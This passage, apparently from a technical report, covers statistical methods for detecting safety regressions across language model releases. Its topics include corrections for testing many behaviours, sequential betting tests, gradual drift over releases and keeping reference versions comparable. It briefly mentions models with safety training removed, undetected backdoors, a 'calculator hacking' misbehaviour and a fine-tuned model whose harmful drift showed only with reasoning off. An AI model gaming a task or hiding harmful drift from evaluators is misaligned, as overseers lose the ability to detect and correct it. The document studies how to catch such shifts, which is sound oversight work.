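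Long agent runs are another untested case. The functions in the table had median lengths of 17 to 56 tokens, whereas an agent may write many thousands of tokens and receive unpredictable results from its tools. Angell and colleagues give formulas that extend importance sampling to hidden reasoning and multi-turn conversations, but they tested only single replies from models without hidden reasoning.

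Outsiders who can only send prompts and read replies cannot use most of these methods, because they lack the model's weights and full token probabilities. They can still forecast the worst prompts through repeated sampling, or count failures directly. A regulator wanting independent estimates of very rare failures would therefore need deeper access to both versions.

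## How should many behaviors and many releases be tested?

A developer who tests 20 behaviors at the 5% level should expect one false alarm per release even if nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

Testing 20 behaviors is realistic, since Williams and colleagues tracked that many for GPT-5.4. False alarms also build up over time because developers repeat the tests at every release and may check the results many times before deciding.

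### What it costs to correct for 20 tests

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 behaviors needs a p-value below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. In the sample-size formula, 1.96 becomes 3.02, and detecting a doubling from 0.1% takes about 44,700 trials per version instead of 23,500. The number of trials rises slowly after that, to about 56,000 per version for 100 behaviors.

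*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer changes. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

A looser approach controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the behaviors flagged. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the one at rank $i$ with $i\times0.05/20$, and flags every behavior up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes it as much less conservative than Bonferroni and suited to exploratory work. The number of trials it requires depends on how many behaviors have really changed. The table gives the approximate number per version for an 80% chance of detecting each doubling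 from 0.1%.

| Correction | 1 of 20 doubled | 5 of 20 doubled | 10 of 20 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23,500 | 23,500 | 23,500 |
| Bonferroni | 44,700 | 44,700 | 44,700 |
| Holm | 44,700 | 43,200 | 41,200 |
| False discovery rate | 44,400 | 34,700 | 29,900 |

Tests that grade the same replies for 20 behaviors are rarely independent. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections are valid under any kind of dependence between tests, as *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) notes. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests but only some kinds of dependence. With any method, developers must count every comparison they made. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, highlights eight comparisons among nine models but corrects for all 36 possible pairs.

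The choice of method can decide whether a serious regression counts. Suppose again that OpenAI's production rates come from 500,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. Without a correction, 13 of the 20 behaviors changed significantly, and 12 of those survive Bonferroni. The one that drops out is disallowed sexual content involving minors, which rose from about 36 failures to 86, with a p-value of about 0.008. It narrowly fails Holm's threshold of 0.00625 and easily passes the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold of 0.0325. (These p-values ignore drift in users' requests, which would weaken all of them.)

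### Why a safety team may prefer false alarms

Missing a safety regression is often worse than raising a false alarm, yet the usual design accepts a 20% chance of missing a change and only a 5% chance of a false alarm. A false alarm leads to some extra testing, whereas missing a doubling of a 0.1% failure rate would allow 2.5 million extra failures a day at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume.

If a developer releases every version that shows no significant harm, a stricter correction for multiple tests makes release easier. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives the example of an update whose true score is 0.20 lower than its predecessor's, with a tolerance of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10. A developer following this rule would release the update 56% of the time, or 90% of the time after correcting for 20 tests. A developer using a non-inferiority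 test would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

A developer who requires non-inferiority on all 20 behaviors doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because a version that is unacceptable on any behavior must still pass that behavior's test. But requiring a pass on every test makes good versions more likely to be rejected. If an unchanged version has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it passes all of them about 1% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 2.3 times as many trials.

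Retesting the flagged behaviors on a fresh sample keeps both false alarms and missed changes low. An unchanged behavior fails two independent 5% tests at most once in 400 times, which matches Bonferroni's 0.0025. With 30,900 trials per version in each round, a true doubling has an 89% chance of detection in each round and an 80% chance in both. If every behavior needs its own prompts and one of the 20 has doubled, the two rounds take about 675,000 trials per version, compared with 894,000 under Bonferroni. If the same replies can be used to test all 20 behaviors, the second round doesn't reduce the number of replies needed, but the grader only has to check the second batch for about two behaviors. A team that is especially worried about missing regressions can loosen the first threshold, but it will have to run more second rounds.

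The second sample must be analyzed separately from the first. Behaviors get flagged partly by chance, and pooling the two samples would carry that chance error into the final result. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, kept the samples separate when studying how training on harmful advice changes two small open models. A preliminary run covered seven traits and found the clearest shifts in two, so Kaplan wrote new questions for those two and reported only the new results. The overall score across all seven traits had not moved, which suggests that testing a single average to avoid the correction for multiple tests can miss shifts in individual traits.

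### Failures that nobody listed

These corrections start from a list of behaviors, but a new version may fail in a way that isn't on it. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies for new types of misbehavior, and set out in advance how common a type would have to be for the search to catch it reliably. They assumed that there were at most 10 new types and that the search would find any type that occurred at least 10 times. They allowed a 5% chance of missing anything above the threshold, or 0.5% for each type. The threshold is the lowest rate $\theta$ that satisfies

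$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{N}{k}\theta^k(1-\theta)^{N-k}\le\frac{0.05}{10}$$

where $N$ is the number of replies. For rates this low, only the expected count $N\theta$ matters. The chance of nine or fewer occurrences falls to 0.5% when the expected count is 20, and 20 in 700,000 is 2.86 per 100,000.

The expected count has to be twice the required 10 because the actual count varies by chance. A type that occurs at 1.4 per 100,000 would reach 10 occurrences only 54% of the time, and one at 1 per 100,000 only 17%. The search found nothing new, but a type just below the threshold could still occur about 70,000 times in 2.5 billion daily messages.

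The limit of 10 types matters little, since allowing for 100 would raise the threshold only to 3.4 per 100,000. The assumption about the search matters much more. If the search recognizes only half of the occurrences, the threshold doubles to 5.7 per 100,000. If it misses some types however often they occur, the guarantee fails at any sample size. So far, the only evidence that the search works is that it found calculator hacking in hindsight. A stronger check would be to plant 10 examples of each of about 60 invented misbehaviors. By the rule of three, finding all 60 types would show that the search catches at least 95% of such types.

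Another approach compares the two versions directly. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and describes a difference between the versions. A blinded test on held-out replies then checks the description, with the false discovery rate set at 5%. The held-out replies provide a fresh second sample, but the method suits common changes better than rare ones. If a version fails 1% of the time, 20 of its replies have only an 18% chance of including a failure.

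### Stopping at the first significant result

Suppose a developer plans 10,000 trials per version, tests for a difference after every 1,000 and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. Each check adds another chance that random variation will produce a p-value that low, and stopping prevents the developer from seeing whether the difference would have faded with more trials. By the normal approximation, ten equally spaced checks raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19%. This is less than the 40% for ten separate experiments because each check reuses the earlier trials. With unlimited checking, a false alarm is certain eventually.

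A *sequential test* allows continuous checking without this inflation. One kind treats the evidence as winnings from a bet. Suppose the developer runs both versions side by side and looks only at the failures, which are equally likely to come from either version if nothing has changed. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1, multiplying it by 4/3 whenever the new version fails and by 2/3 whenever the old one does. If the failure rates are equal, the two multipliers are equally likely and average to 1, so the bet has no expected profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check as often as they like and use a stake of 20 as the alarm.

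In the running example, 10 old failures and 20 new ones give

$$\left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^{20}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10}\approx 5.5$$

which is well short of an alarm. If the rate has really doubled, the alarm comes after about 55 failures on average, although an 80% chance of reaching it takes roughly 80. A one-sided test of fixed size needs about 56 for the same power. The sequential test saves most when the change is large, since a tripling would trigger it after about 27 failures on average.

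These multipliers are suited to detecting a doubling of the rate. If the rate has risen by only a fifth, the stake tends to shrink, and the test will probably never raise an alarm. The developer seldom knows the size of the change in advance, so a practical test has to adjust its bets based on the data as they arrive.

### An auditing test that learns its bets

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, gave this job to a small neural network. Both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring program rates each reply between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. If $b_t$ is the old model's score on prompt $t$ and $b'_t$ the new one's, the stake becomes

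$$W_t=W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The network $\phi$ sets each bet after training only on earlier prompts, so the bet can't depend on the result. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ shrinks the stake slightly with each prompt, so small differences do not trigger an alarm.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and saved 10 stages of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, their test detected even the least altered stages of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs. When they compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%. Repeatedly checking a standard test gave false alarms in 2 of 24 runs for two models and none for the third, while their own test gave one in 24 for one model and none for the others. This difference of a few runs is weak evidence, and the case against repeatedly checking a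 standard test depends on the mathematics.

The test works less well for rare failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 2,000 prompts yield about two failures, but an alarm requires at least five failures because the limits on $\phi$ let each one at most double the stake. The tolerance is also an absolute difference, so for a yes-or-no behavior, the strict setting in the toxicity experiments, $\varepsilon=0.0038$, would allow a rise from 0.1% to 0.48%. Richter and colleagues warn that the test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as hidden backdoors.

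Later work reduces the amount of human labeling. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) collects labels only where the two versions disagree. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) adds a language-model judge that helps choose which prompts people label, and its test classifies the change as improved, worsened or negligible. The paper found that concentrating labels on the prompts where the judge is unsure can backfire. In one simulation, this approach needed 1,426 labels with a judge that was 93.3% accurate and 2,743 with one that was 99.9% accurate, because an unexpected result on a rarely checked prompt could distort the whole estimate. This matters for rare failures, where a grader confidently passes nearly every reply. But the paper measured both versions' accuracy, and even its smallest tolerance on real data,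 two percentage points, would classify a rise in failures from 0.1% to 2% as negligible.

Monitoring after release has no fixed end, so it will eventually raise a false alarm. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) therefore controls the average number of observations before one occurs. The monitor learns what to look for as it runs, and in the paper's experiments 30 examples from before the change were enough to keep false alarms under control. For a behavior with a 0.1% rate, 30 examples would contain no instance of it 97% of the time, so a developer would need a much larger baseline.

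### Five small rises

If five successive releases each raise a failure rate by a factor of 1.2, the overall increase is a factor of $1.2^5\approx2.5$. By the failures-needed rule, detecting each individual increase takes about 950 failures, while detecting the overall increase takes about 43. With a base rate of 0.1%, detecting the first increase takes 431,000 trials per version, while comparing the last version with the original takes about 12,400 per version.

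Suppose the developer runs 23,500 fresh trials of each version at every release, enough to detect a doubling. The developer would then have a 10% to 15% chance of detecting the increase at each step, and would miss all five increases about half the time. Comparing the last version with the original, using the same number of trials, would detect the total rise 97% of the time.

The GPT-5 series may contain a real example of a gradual rise that is missed when each release is compared only with the one before. Disallowed depictions of violence went from 7.7 per 100,000 replies to 11.3, 11.4 and 13.7 over four releases. If the first three rates come from 200,000 replies each and the last from 700,000, no change between consecutive releases is significant, but the rise from first to last has a p-value of about 0.03. This evidence is only suggestive, because violence is one of nine content categories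 in the comparison and users' requests may have changed over the seven months.

A trend test also uses the versions in between. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) applied one to the values expressed by 22 versions from six model families, comparing the actual release order with random reorderings. If the same test were applied to failure rates, the probability of six versions falling in strictly rising order by chance would be 1 in 720. With the four GPT-5 versions, the lowest probability the test could give is 1 in 24.

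Medical statisticians call gradual decline through repeated approvals *bio-creep*. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated diagnostic software that keeps changing after approval, and found that bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies that don't control errors across the whole series of approvals. One such policy compares each update only with the current version, which lets small losses accumulate. Another compares each update only with the original, which would let a much-improved product decline to its original level of performance. A developer should therefore compare each release with both its predecessor and a fixed older version, which doubles the number of tests. For updates that keep arriving, Zhou, Xie and Liu point to e-LOND, a procedure that controls the false discovery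 rate over the whole sequence.

### Keeping the old version comparable

The fixed version is hard to preserve. Developers retire old models, and outsiders then lose access to them. Providers also sometimes update a model that is still available without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful conduct in long chats had flipped. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a test that uses few tokens to check whether the model behind a name has changed at all. Outsiders can use it to decide when to repeat the safety tests.

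When a reference version must be retired, Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a *bridge test* that compares it directly with its replacement. The losses that each bridge test allows add up, so Lonkar also derives a limit on the total decline along the chain. The proposal is theoretical, with a simulation but no test on a real agent. The version with the lowest measured rate is a poor choice of reference, because it was probably lucky and later versions would seem worse by comparison.

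Graders change too, and a grader's biases can cancel out of a comparison only if the same grader scores both versions. After OpenAI changed its graders, it had to recompute GPT-5's results on its hard prompts. Regrading like this is possible only if the developer has kept the old replies or can generate them again, so archiving the replies along with the scores is an easy precaution.

Prompts and settings are harder to hold fixed, because a two-year-old prompt set may not represent current use well. The developer can run both versions on the original prompts, to keep the series comparable, and on recent ones, to measure the change users now face. An old model may lack tools that recent prompts require, which would cause some of its failures. The reasoning setting can hide drift. In Kaplan's experiment, one model trained on data that was up to three-quarters harmful advice answered much like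 a model trained on correct advice until Kaplan turned its reasoning off.
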